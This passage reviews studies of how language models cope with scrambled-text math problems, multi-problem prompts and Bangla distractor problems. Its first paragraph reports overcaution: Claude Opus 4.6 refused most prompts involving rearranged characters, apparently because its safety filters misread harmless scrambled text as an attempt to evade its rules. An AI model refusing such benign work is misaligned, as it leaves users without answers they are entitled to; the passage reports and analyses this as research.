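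Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% for a different reason. It refused to answer most of the prompts that involved rearranging characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. These refusals leave a user without an answer, but they have nothing to do with how well the model reasons. On the audited GSM-NoOp problems, an older kind of test, the same model lost at most 2 points.

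The other failures could come from decoding the text, solving the problem, or both. Several results point to decoding. All the models did fairly well on the substitutions, which leave most words intact. The worst results came when the rules broke words into separate characters, and some open models then solved nothing. Reversing the letters of a familiar word such as "apples", or spreading them across a grid, turns it into an unfamiliar string of tokens.

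The two grids with alternating directions use the same mathematics, so a model's mathematical ability can't explain a difference between its scores on them. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% when the text ran along the rows and 65% when it ran along the columns. Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved 16% and about 1%, respectively.

Decoding the text also uses up tokens. The researchers stopped every answer at about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. When the text was arranged around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems, so it must often have reached the limit. The limit can't explain all the failures, however, since Qwen averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column grid.

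To study reasoning without any decoding, the researchers gave models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open model did worse on that last problem than on a problem given alone. The closed models held up better, but the researchers tested them only on single problems and sequences of four because of the cost. The researchers call this "intra-query attention dilution", meaning that the model's work on earlier problems draws attention away from the current one.

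In the open models the researchers examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier problems while the model was solving the last one. The researchers didn't test whether blocking this attention improved accuracy, so the result doesn't show that it caused the errors. Some answers also hit the limit of 128,000 tokens, which can itself cause a failure on the final problem.

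This experiment shows that the open models have a second weakness, but not how many of the scrambled problems they failed because of it. Grading the decoded text separately would test this more directly. If a model decodes a problem perfectly but still fails it more often than the original, the failure is in its reasoning.

The results of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are evidence against a general shift, at least for these models from early 2026. The researchers tested the open models only on AIME problems, so the necessary comparison is missing for them. These models probably solve nearly all of GSM8K, but that would not show that they can ignore distractors added to grade-school problems. Some of the five were trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, which was fairly insensitive to premise order, but they may not share that insensitivity. The test also included no ordinary model, and one of similar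 size might well have done even worse on the scrambled text.

### Distractors in Bangla

Most of these tests are in English, and a model may be more fragile in a language that is rarer in its training data. For *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) collected about 1,700 school problems in Bangla. They tested the two models that had done best on the whole set, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, on 60 problems with up to four distractors each. Every distractor contained one number and fitted the story. With two distractors, both models lost about 20% of their accuracy.

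Gemini is the only reasoning-trained model of the two, since V3 is an ordinary model. Their drops were about the same with two distractors, and V3 did worse than Gemini with three or four. This is at most a slight hint that reasoning helped, because the prompt also asked for only the answer, which seriously handicaps a model like V3 that doesn't reason before it answers.

The sample is also small. A 20-point drop on 60 problems is a difference of 12 problems. If accuracy fell from 85% to 65%, for example, the margin of error on the drop would be about 15 points either way.

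One published problem shows how such a distractor can mislead a model. Mintu has fewer toy cars than Sentu. If Sentu gave Mintu two cars, they would have the same number, but Sentu instead takes two from Mintu and then has twice as many as him. The correct answer is that Mintu started with 10 cars and Sentu with 14. Gemini solved this, but when also told that there were fewer than 25 cars in total, it answered 6 and 10. These numbers fit the added fact, and the two would be equal if Sentu gave Mintu two cars, but after taking two Sentu would have 12 and Mintu 4, which is three times as many rather than twice.

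V3 kept the right answer. When Prama and colleagues added the price of each car and the hours the boys played, both models treated these facts as irrelevant. Gemini went wrong on a true statement about the quantity it had to find, which even a careful solver would want to check.

The researchers also translated the 60 problems into English, and both models' accuracy rose by about 6.5%, or roughly four problems, which suggests that the language causes some errors. But they seem to have translated only the versions without distractors, and they report no scores for either model on GSM8K or GSM-IC. The same distractors might have done just as much harm in English, so the results don't show that the models are more sensitive to distractors in Bangla.
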